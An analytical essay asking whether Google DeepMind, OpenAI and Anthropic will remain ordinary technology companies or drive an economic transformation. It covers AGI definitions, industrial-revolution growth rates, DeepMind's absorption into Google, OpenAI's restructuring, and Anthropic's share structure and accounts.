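# Will DeepMind and Other AI Labs Remain Ordinary Technology Companies or Become the Centre of a Transformation?

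## What the question asks and how to measure an answer

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They sell access to their models to consumers, programmers and other businesses. Google DeepMind, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Some of the people who built these firms say their product will change human life more than industrialisation did. The question is whether a new economic era is starting inside these firms, or whether they are software businesses whose founders expect too much of their product.

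An ordinary technology company, however large, sells products, answers to its shareholders, competes with rivals for customers and staff, and works under the same law as other firms. By most of these tests, Google DeepMind looked quite ordinary in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, had given up the chief executive's title to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, is a senior vice president who reports to Alphabet's chief executive. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. The lab's next flagship model was months late, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic.

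In the same day's announcements, Hassabis also told his staff that artificial general intelligence was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. A company can be right about this even if it misses launch dates and loses people to competitors, so its day-to-day conduct can't settle the question.

### AGI, general-purpose technology and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do the full range of human mental work, but whether it already exists depends on the definition. Hassabis set a high bar in a July 2026 essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, where he called AGI "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and put it a few years off. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a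 looser definition, AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and cites work that classes today's models as AGI already. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that the concept is well defined. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, he accepted that very powerful AI is possible but described a continuum with no single point at which AGI arrives. If he is right, there will be no date on which everyone can agree that the labs have reached their goal.

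A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, improves for decades and spreads through most of the economy. Hassabis called AI "maybe *the* general purpose technology" in a conversation at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). Many people who expect nothing revolutionary from AI would agree that it belongs in this class, so the label does little to settle whether AI labs will become the centre of a transformation.

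Transformative AI is a much stronger term, and it refers to an effect. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

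- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the main driver, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

None of this requires AGI. A system that was very good at a few sciences but poor at everything else might qualify. Karnofsky also noted that neither version strictly implies the other. AI that *could* do half the world's paid work would meet the detailed version as soon as it existed, but it would not bring about a transition until firms and governments put it to use, a process economists call diffusion.

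Readers tend to underestimate how large a change Karnofsky's definition requires. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking foundation for which he wrote, found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it resembles the common talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places the effects that business writers have in mind when they compare AI to electricity far short of Karnofsky's threshold. Someone who calls AI "the new electricity" is therefore forecasting a much smaller change than Hassabis is, though they may sound as though they agree with him.

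### How fast the industrial revolution was

Industrialisation is a useful comparison because economic historians have measured it. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) brings together estimates of real income per person across more than nine centuries in Britain, where the industrial revolution began. The right-hand column below shows its growth rates as doubling times.

| Period | Growth of income per person, % a year | Years to double at that rate |
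|---|---|---|
| 1086–1700 (England) | 0.13 | about 530 |
| 1700–1750s (Great Britain) | 0.19 | 365 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 158 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 94 |
| 1870–1913 (United Kingdom) | 0.8 | 87 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4 | 29 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.7 | 41 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.4 | 29 |
| 2007–2018 | 0.3 | 231 |

These numbers are small for what Broadberry calls arguably the most important development in world history. Income per person rose about 2.3-fold between 1700 and 1870, and the fastest growth came much later, in the second half of the twentieth century. A Londoner in 1790 with modern national accounts would have seen growth of less than half a percent a year, and could reasonably have concluded that little was changing.

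Income per person had already grown slightly faster than 0.74% in the decades after the Black Death (0.76%) and again in the later seventeenth century (0.82%). The population was shrinking in both periods, very sharply in the first, which left more land and capital for each survivor. After 1800, income per person rose even though the population was growing by 1.34% a year. Broadberry also stresses that Britain's gains lasted because its years of negative growth were few and mild. AI-driven growth would therefore be strong evidence of a transformation if it lasted for decades, but weak evidence if it lasted only a few years, however fast it was.

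Productivity estimates also suggest a slow start. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* that English productivity grew by 2% per *decade* between 1600 and 1800, and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. An economy can be well into a transformation before most of its workers see better pay. Real wages stagnated through the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, which the paper attributes to rapid population growth.

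### What "10 times faster" implies

In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said that AI would have "10 times the impact" of the industrial revolution and arrive "10 times faster", over a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two into a hundredfold and called even that probably an underestimate. (He had been a little more careful the summer before, when Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, quoted him as saying "maybe 10 times faster".)

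He didn't say what units impact comes in, so we can start with speed alone. If income per person doubles in T years, its yearly growth rate g satisfies (1 + g)^T = 2. With T at 100 years, g is 0.7%, close to Britain's rate in the first half of the nineteenth century. With T at 10 years, g is 7.2%. So if AI had only the same effect as industrialisation, but ten times faster, income per person would have to grow by about 7% a year for a decade. No growth rate in Broadberry's table comes near that. China has grown at such rates, but it was catching up with richer countries and could borrow existing technology.

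Adding the tenfold impact makes the figures much higher. If it means ten times the added income, a gain of 1,000% where industrialisation brought 100%, income rises elevenfold in a decade, or 27% a year. If it means ten doublings where there was one, income doubles every year and ends the decade about a thousand times higher. Hassabis probably meant neither. He was talking about disease, energy and the human condition as much as money, and he told his audience that he was "a little bit astounded" by economists who ask where AI shows up in GDP. But that is a fair question to ask anyone who uses the industrial revolution as the unit of measurement.

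Other people use the same comparison to mean much slower growth. To model emissions, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses growth rates for an unremarkable AI future and a revolutionary one. Without AI, growth of income per person in the model slows to 1.8% a year by 2100. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth settles at around 2.1%. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. At that rate income per person doubles every 17 years, but growth only gets that fast at the end of the century. Hassabis's timetable implies a doubling every ten years, starting more or less now.

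Which of these deserves the name depends on what we hold fixed. British growth per person rose about fourfold between the early eighteenth and the early nineteenth century. A fourfold rise from 1.8% would be 7.2%. Measured by how many times faster growth becomes, Hassabis's speed claim is therefore equivalent to about one industrial revolution, and the 4.1% path to roughly half of one.

The low end of the range is hard to observe. The difference between 1.8% and 2.1% annual growth adds up to about 3% of income after ten years, which ordinary recessions and recoveries could easily hide. Growth figures also miss some kinds of transformation. If AI-run surveillance made authoritarian governments permanent, that might satisfy Karnofsky's definition without adding anything to GDP.

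### The size of the change and the place of the labs in it

How large a change AI brings is a separate question from whether the labs are at its centre, but people often answer the first and think they have answered both. Even if income per person started to double every decade, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might not control the result or make much money from it. A lab is at the centre if it keeps a large share of the gains as profit (economists call this value capture), or if its own decisions steer the change because nobody can do without it.

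Without redistribution, Growiec and colleagues expect the gains from transformative AI to go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centres, because the cost of training restricts the market to a handful of firms. But in their model, once AI can do every essential task, cognitive work is no longer the scarce input. Chips and robots become the bottleneck, and their owners' share of income climbs towards 100%. On that reasoning, a lab that rents its computers could build transformative AI while most of the income from it goes to the computers' owners. Alphabet, which owns data centres, would be better placed.

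Size and place together give four possible outcomes.

The least dramatic outcome is a modest change in which the labs are ordinary suppliers. This happened with spreadsheets, which changed office work everywhere, while VisiCalc, the program that started the change, disappeared within a few years as competitors overtook it. Economic growth near 2%, falling prices for AI models and customers who switch suppliers freely would all fit this outcome. A lasting rise in growth to 4%, or a lab that its customers could not leave, would rule it out.

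A lab might also become very powerful while the economy carries on much as before. Google came to dominate web search and became one of the richest companies in the world, while British income per person grew by 0.3% a year between 2007 and 2018. Years of high profits at one or two labs, with economic growth still in its usual range, would be evidence of this outcome. Persistent price wars would count against it. Hassabis described the present rivalry among the labs as probably the most ferocious that the technology industry has seen, which suggests that none of them has a secure monopoly yet.

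One easily overlooked possibility is that AI transforms the world while the companies that make it remain minor players. Boulton & Watt, the Birmingham firm that built James Watt's steam engines, remained an engineering business while steam power transformed the world. The same could happen with AI if models became cheap and interchangeable, perhaps because most users relied on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The gains would then go to drug companies, manufacturers, chipmakers and consumers. A government takeover of the leading lab would have a similar result, since the technology would stay central but the company would not. Accelerating economic growth alongside shrinking profit margins at the labs would be evidence of a transformation without the labs at its centre, while lab profits that grew faster than the economy for many years would be evidence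 against it.

A vast change with the labs at its centre has no close precedent, so the example here is hypothetical. A lab's AI takes over most of the lab's own research and produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. If this feedback loop put one lab far enough ahead, that lab could sell or withhold something that science, industry and defence all depended on. DeepMind pitched a similar idea to investors in 2010, when it proposed to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". Measurements showing that AI does a growing share of AI research would be evidence for this outcome only if the gap between the leading lab and its rivals were also widening. If every lab automates its research at about the same pace, progress may be very fast without any lab getting far ahead.

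Evidence about the size of the change comes from economic theory, measurements of AI doing research, AI's effects so far on work, output and science, and forecasts. Evidence about the labs' place in it comes from their ownership and accounts, what happened to the firms behind earlier technologies, and how governments treat the labs. A state that treats a lab like an arms manufacturer no longer regards it as an ordinary company, whatever its accounts show. Growth statistics are the most direct test of size, but they are likely to be among the last to change. Watt's engines were in use in the 1770s, but British growth per person did not reach 0.74% until the following century. Prices, profit margins, the gap between rival labs and the share of research that AI performs should all change sooner.

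## DeepMind's record inside Google, 2010 to 2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, planning to solve intelligence first and everything else afterwards. This plan gave investors very little basis for valuing the company. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for the magazine *1843*, describes how Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, mainly to get one minute with the conference's funder, the billionaire Peter Thiel. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee the result. Thiel had told the same conference a year earlier that he most feared the singularity would take too long. He supplied £1.4m of the £2m that DeepMind raised.

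Hassabis also had a more conventional plan, in which DeepMind would design video games and spend the proceeds on research. Google bought the company in January 2014, so he never had to test the plan.

### The 2014 sale and its conditions

Hodson puts the price at $600m, while Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, puts it at $400m. DeepMind had plenty of cash and didn't need to sell. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power without its control, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating for that.

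The most unusual term was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the lab ever built any, to an Ethics Board. Hodson learned of this from a person familiar with the deal, who insisted that the contract gave DeepMind solid legal protection against its owner. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so his account depends on anonymous sources. If they were right, Google spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a company and agreed not to control the technology it existed to build. No one buys an ordinary software firm on those terms, although Google had to give up nothing until AGI arrived.

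Outsiders have never seen the text of the agreement, so it is hard to tell what became of it. By 2021 the arrangement looked much weaker. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work. Such a board can advise Google but is unlikely to keep a valuable technology from the company.

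Hassabis's other condition was that Google keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google made a similar promise for the whole company in 2018, after a backlash over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

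More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Google to reconsider. In May, a group of London staff launched the first formal union bid at a frontier lab, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, treats the deal as a plain breach of the terms on which Hassabis sold DeepMind. The breach may be less clear in law, because Google later merged DeepMind with one of its own labs and the combined lab built Gemini, so it is difficult to say which parts of Gemini are "DeepMind's technology". Whatever its legal force, the condition didn't make Google behave differently from most of its competitors, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals without having made any such promise.

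An earlier episode had tested the lab's independence. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman to supply British hospitals with Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient is getting worse. He appointed an outside panel to review the work and promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind Health would become part of it. The hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind replied to Hodson that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that a service run by Google could still keep patient data separate from Google's other products.

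In its first five years as DeepMind's owner, Google took over the part of the company that had outside customers but, in Hodson's judgment, interfered very little with the core AGI research.

### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years to get a firmer guarantee than Google's restraint. In May 2021, Parmy Olson of *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April. According to Singh, the leaders' proposals had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. The Verge Today, citing Olson's report, said they reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

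British non-profits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members but no shareholders, so nobody can own them, sell them or draw dividends from them. Had DeepMind taken that form, Google would have needed a contract to use whatever the lab produced, much as an outside customer would. Google would also have given up an asset whose heavy losses it had covered for seven years. It would have refused whether it saw DeepMind as an ordinary investment or expected it to build the most valuable technology in history, so we can't infer from the refusal which view it took.

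Google's own founders had once demanded similar freedom. Larry Page and Sergey Brin opened their 2004 letter to prospective shareholders: "Google is not a conventional company. We do not intend to become one." They warned that they would make risky long-term bets whatever the effect on quarterly earnings, and they kept shares with ten votes each so that outside investors couldn't stop them. DeepMind's founders wanted the same protection from Google, but they were trying to improve their terms years after selling the whole company, whereas Page and Brin had set theirs before selling shares to the public.

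Page had been DeepMind's most important ally at the top of Alphabet, and once said that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. He stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, more than a year before the talks ended, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took over. The 2004 letter had promised that Google's founders would run it in an unconventional way, but DeepMind could not hold their successor to that promise.

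### Who paid for the work

DeepMind has never supported itself by selling things to the public. In 2017, by Hodson's figures, it billed other Alphabet companies £54m for services such as software that cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres, but spent £200m on staff alone. Researchers wondered privately whether Ruth Porat, Alphabet's cost-cutting finance chief, would put DeepMind on hold, as she had done with Google Fiber, the group's internet-service business.

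A few years later DeepMind was reporting large profits. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

| £ million | 2017 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from other Alphabet companies | 54 | 1,527 | 1,325 |
| Profit or loss after tax | −282 | 113 | 174 |

All of DeepMind's income in 2023 and 2024 came from other parts of Alphabet, which paid it for research and development. DeepMind and these companies agree the fee between them and include a margin over costs, as tax authorities generally expect when companies in one group trade across borders. DeepMind's profit therefore depends on that margin. In 2024 fees fell by 13% but profit rose by 54%, because fees exceeded administrative costs by about 19%, up from 10% the year before. Since Alphabet was moving money between its own companies, this profit does not show that DeepMind's work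 is worth more than it costs, as profit from outside customers would.

Other details in the accounts support the same conclusion. Google LLC promised in writing to support the company for at least another twelve months. Other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. Neither of its two directors in 2024 was a DeepMind founder. It paid a dividend of £175m in 2023, more than it earned that year. At the end of 2024 it still had £559m of accumulated losses, covered by £1,115m of capital from the group. In July 2025 the directors wrote under "future developments" that "no future changes" were anticipated in the business. That is boilerplate, but it is at odds with one founder's expectation of transforming the human condition within a few years.

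According to its accounts, then, DeepMind is a research contractor with a single client. But the accounts can't show whether Google's AI makes money, because they cover only one British company and leave out the former Google Brain researchers in California and Google's earnings from Gemini. The directors even reported that the 2023 merger with Google Brain, the largest change in the lab's history, had "no impact" on the company's operations.

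### The merger with Google Brain

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, in response to competition from OpenAI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". It announced the merger in April 2023. According to Sifted, DeepMind had until then operated largely independently and been free to pursue research that had no immediate use. Hassabis now led a much bigger organisation, but it had to deliver a product.

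Hassabis ran the lab more like a game studio than a university department. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with his biographer, describes how he brought in "strike teams", a method he knew from video games. He moved researchers from separate projects to shared code with a defined goal. Within two and a half years, Gemini was ahead of OpenAI's models on benchmarks. The release of Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare its own code red in late 2025.

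Meanwhile Google was tying the lab more closely to headquarters. In April 2024 Pichai told staff, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, that merging the labs had been part of an effort to "simplify our structure and improve velocity and execution". In June 2025 he made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a senior vice president and Google's first chief AI architect, in charge of putting DeepMind's models into Google's products. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reports that he would answer directly to Pichai in the new role. He also stayed on as DeepMind's technology chief and still reported to Hassabis in that job, according to a longer version of the Reuters story. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California to do both jobs, and he reported to both men for a little over a year.

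Google soon lost the lead it had gained with Gemini 3. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had neglected coding since the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Coding then became the basis of the most successful new AI products. If the engineer is right, Google let its existing business set the priorities of a laboratory that Hassabis had founded to build AGI, a mistake that companies with a profitable old product often make.

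### The reorganisation of August 2026

When Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist on 5 August 2026, nobody inherited his title of chief executive. The memos to staff by Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, set out who would do what instead. Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai, took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Hassabis kept his job at the head of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun out in 2021. (In October, according to Koopman (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation*, Isomorphic was reportedly looking for new funding at up to that price.)

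Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the lab. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" and said many colleagues were upset about losing some of their separation from Alphabet. Counterpoint Research's *Google’s AI Strategy is in its own ‘Discovery Loop’* (2026) described "a research lab turned into a P&L", meaning a unit judged by its profit and loss. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

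Google had commercial reasons to want tighter control. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and Alphabet was growing quickly in the businesses that depend on such models. Two weeks before the reorganisation, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that revenue had risen by 24% in a year, and cloud computing revenue by 82%. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well from AI even without the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud and the applications. He considered winning on models "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. In his memo, Hassabis praised the lab as "the AI engine room of Google", which also implies that it powers the company without setting its direction.

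Pichai and Hassabis gave a different explanation for the change. Pichai told staff that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time outside the company, that the two had long discussed a role devoted to shaping the future of AGI, and that this work was vital to "Alphabet and humanity". Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture". That explanation is believable. In July he had asked the US government to set up a standards body for frontier AI, and he can campaign for it more easily if he isn't also responsible for a late product. Staff complaints fit this account too. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini team's part of the office, although Google maintained that he was present and often in the London office. If he had already stopped managing Gemini day to day, the new titles mostly formalised that.

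These explanations need not conflict, since the engineers were talking about the lab and the memos were about Hassabis. Google may have absorbed the lab while giving him more freedom. How much authority he still has matters for the larger question. Both memos describe his part in Gemini as advice, and neither gives him the power to delay a model, stop a release or refuse a customer. As chief executive, he at least ran the organisation that built the models. If AGI is as close as he believes, he has given up that control just before it would matter most and must now rely on persuading Pichai. He may have judged that he had little control left to lose, or that governments will decide more than any lab does. On either explanation, the lab now has a more ordinary place in Alphabet than before.

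### Jeff Dean and Discovery Loop

On the same day, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years. His new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan reported that Dean's co-founders are Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all formerly of Google. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Dean told *The New York Times* that outside a public company, the team can make decisions that aren't in the company's purest financial interest.

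Dean's remark implies that financial interest now limits what researchers can do at Alphabet, despite the 2004 letter's claim that the company was unconventional. Dean knows the company about as well as anyone, but his remark is only moderate evidence because senior engineers often leave large companies to found start-ups, which can make them very rich. Alphabet is also a founding investor in the project, will supply its cloud computing and plans to collaborate on some of the research. If Discovery Loop succeeds in automating machine-learning research, Alphabet will own part of it without directing it, an arrangement similar to the one DeepMind's founders asked for and never got.

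Google is pursuing the same goal in-house. At the end of November, Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reported Kavukcuoglu's view that self-improvement was speeding up Google's AI development and helping Gemini compete more closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu runs this project as a senior vice president in an ordinary reporting line, although the project would be extraordinary if it went far enough.

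### How far one firm's history goes

Even if DeepMind set out to transform the world, the record suggests fairly strongly that it ended up as a department of Google. When DeepMind's special status got in the way of something Google wanted, such as a health business, a competitive chatbot or a defence contract, Google generally got its way. The private promises of 2014 did little to prevent this, which is a reason to doubt any safety plan that depends on a founder's understanding with an owner. This history warrants some caution because much of it comes from anonymous staff, and unhappy employees talk to reporters more readily than contented ones.

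But DeepMind's loss of independence is poor evidence that its technology is ordinary. Google left DeepMind alone while it was losing money and working on Go, and took direct control once AI threatened the search business. Owners tend to supervise whatever matters most to them. If Pichai were privately convinced that AGI was two years away, he would have even more reason to control the lab directly, and it would probably be organised much as it is now. Google's control of DeepMind is therefore very little evidence of how large a change the lab's work will bring.

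DeepMind's record also can't show how a lab behaves without a rich parent company. DeepMind never had to find customers to survive, and Alphabet would remain an enormous company if Gemini failed. OpenAI and Anthropic took money from outside investors without selling themselves outright, and their founders tried to write the exceptional terms into the companies' own legal structure.

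## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic, and what their accounts show

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit, so that no shareholder could own what it built. They wanted to develop AGI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return. Backers including Elon Musk pledged $1bn, but donors eventually gave only about $130m.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. Ordinary companies don't promise to help a rival that is about to win, and the promise makes sense only if racing to build AGI would be more dangerous than losing the race.

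### From capped profits to ordinary shares

Donations couldn't pay for the computing power OpenAI needed, so in March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. Such a high cap matters only if the company becomes one of the most profitable in history, which OpenAI's founders thought AGI might make it. They advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

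The non-profit's control of OpenAI has been seriously tested once, and it failed. The board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but it couldn't keep the company together afterwards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the board fired him on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

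In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Microsoft got about 27%. Altman had explained the change in a letter to staff that May. He wrote that capped profits had suited a world with perhaps "one dominant AGI effort", but there were now many strong AGI companies, so OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He also needed money from investors who disliked the caps, so the letter is hardly neutral. But it shows that Altman still expected a transformation, though no longer one with OpenAI alone at its centre.

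### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1bn. Microsoft's licence covered only the technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board, which Microsoft didn't control, would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft could therefore lose access to new models just as they became most valuable.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100bn of profit for its earliest investors. Profit is a strange measure of intelligence. Apple makes about $100bn every year, so a very successful software company could pass the test without being able to do most people's jobs. Competition might also keep prices so low that a system able to do those jobs would fail it.

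In October 2025 the companies gave the decision to an independent panel of experts, and Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that came after AGI. In April 2026 they removed what remained of the trigger, so OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on what its technology can do. When Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, used the phrase "AGI era" in September 2026, it therefore had no effect on the contract.

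Removing the AGI clause made OpenAI a more ordinary business partner, but it is weak evidence about anything else, including whether either company still takes AGI seriously. Microsoft could have accepted the clause if it thought AGI was decades away, but it had every reason to negotiate the clause's removal if it thought AGI was close. OpenAI had a motive too, since few people will buy shares in a company whose largest commercial contract depends on the disputed meaning of "AGI".

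### Who outvotes whom at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company calls its governance structure "novel". The structure has five classes of share, which separate money from votes:

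| Class | Holder | Vote on general matters | Seats on the board of seven | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | 49.9% in total | None alone | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% | Decides three | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | No |
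| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | None | Yes |

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote, however much stock the company issues. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Any four of the seven founders can decide how the share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if no majority forms, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A holders in effect decide the outcome. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them still at Anthropic.

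The trust elects four directors and the founders elect three, so the trust's directors can outvote the founders' on the board. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's directors could in principle remove Dario Amodei despite the founders' 50.1%. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They work through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

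The trust's majority is also weaker than it looks. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) records an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats, so the trust may fully control only three. One of its seats was also empty when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, before the listing. That left three trust directors and three others, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties. The trust couldn't have dismissed him unless one of the other three directors agreed or it first filled the vacancy.

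Anthropic's employees can vote their Class E shares only on certain matters, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff and a popular chief executive similarly defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, though Anthropic's staff have a formal vote. This may be a sensible safeguard if the trust strays from its purpose, but it also means that the trust is least able to stop the company when founders and staff agree, as they might about rushing to release a profitable but dangerous model. Staff could equally be the strongest check on the founders. Anthropic lists among its risks that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, might leave if they thought the company was betraying that mission.

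The trustees choose their own successors, for renewable one-year terms. In late October the four in office were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The list of trustees supports his view, because none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise that trustees should have.

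Founder control is not new, since Page and Brin kept it at Google in 2004. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's trust is unusual because its four seats give people with no financial stake in the company a say that DeepMind's founders never managed to get for anyone outside Google. It is not yet clear whether the trustees would use it against the founders.

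### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic's accounts show a business that was tiny two years ago. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives figures for the first half of 2026, and AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) adds quarterly figures from the amended filing of 2 November. The first-quarter figures below were calculated by subtraction.

| $ billion | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
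|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | −2.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 |

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but an operating loss in the third, when it spent $5.0bn on computing power under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The swing shows how much its results depend on the price and timing of computing power. The business generated $3.9bn in cash over the first half of the year, so it wasn't relying on investors' money alone.

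Anthropic's net loss for the same six months was $80.7bn, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Most of it, $72.4bn, came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1bn on such terms and the shares then triple in value, the note is worth $3bn and the company has to record a $2bn loss, even though it has paid out no money. Anthropic's loss was so large mainly because investors had come to value its shares much more highly. Other items outside its operations added about $7.6bn, and the operating loss was only $0.7bn.

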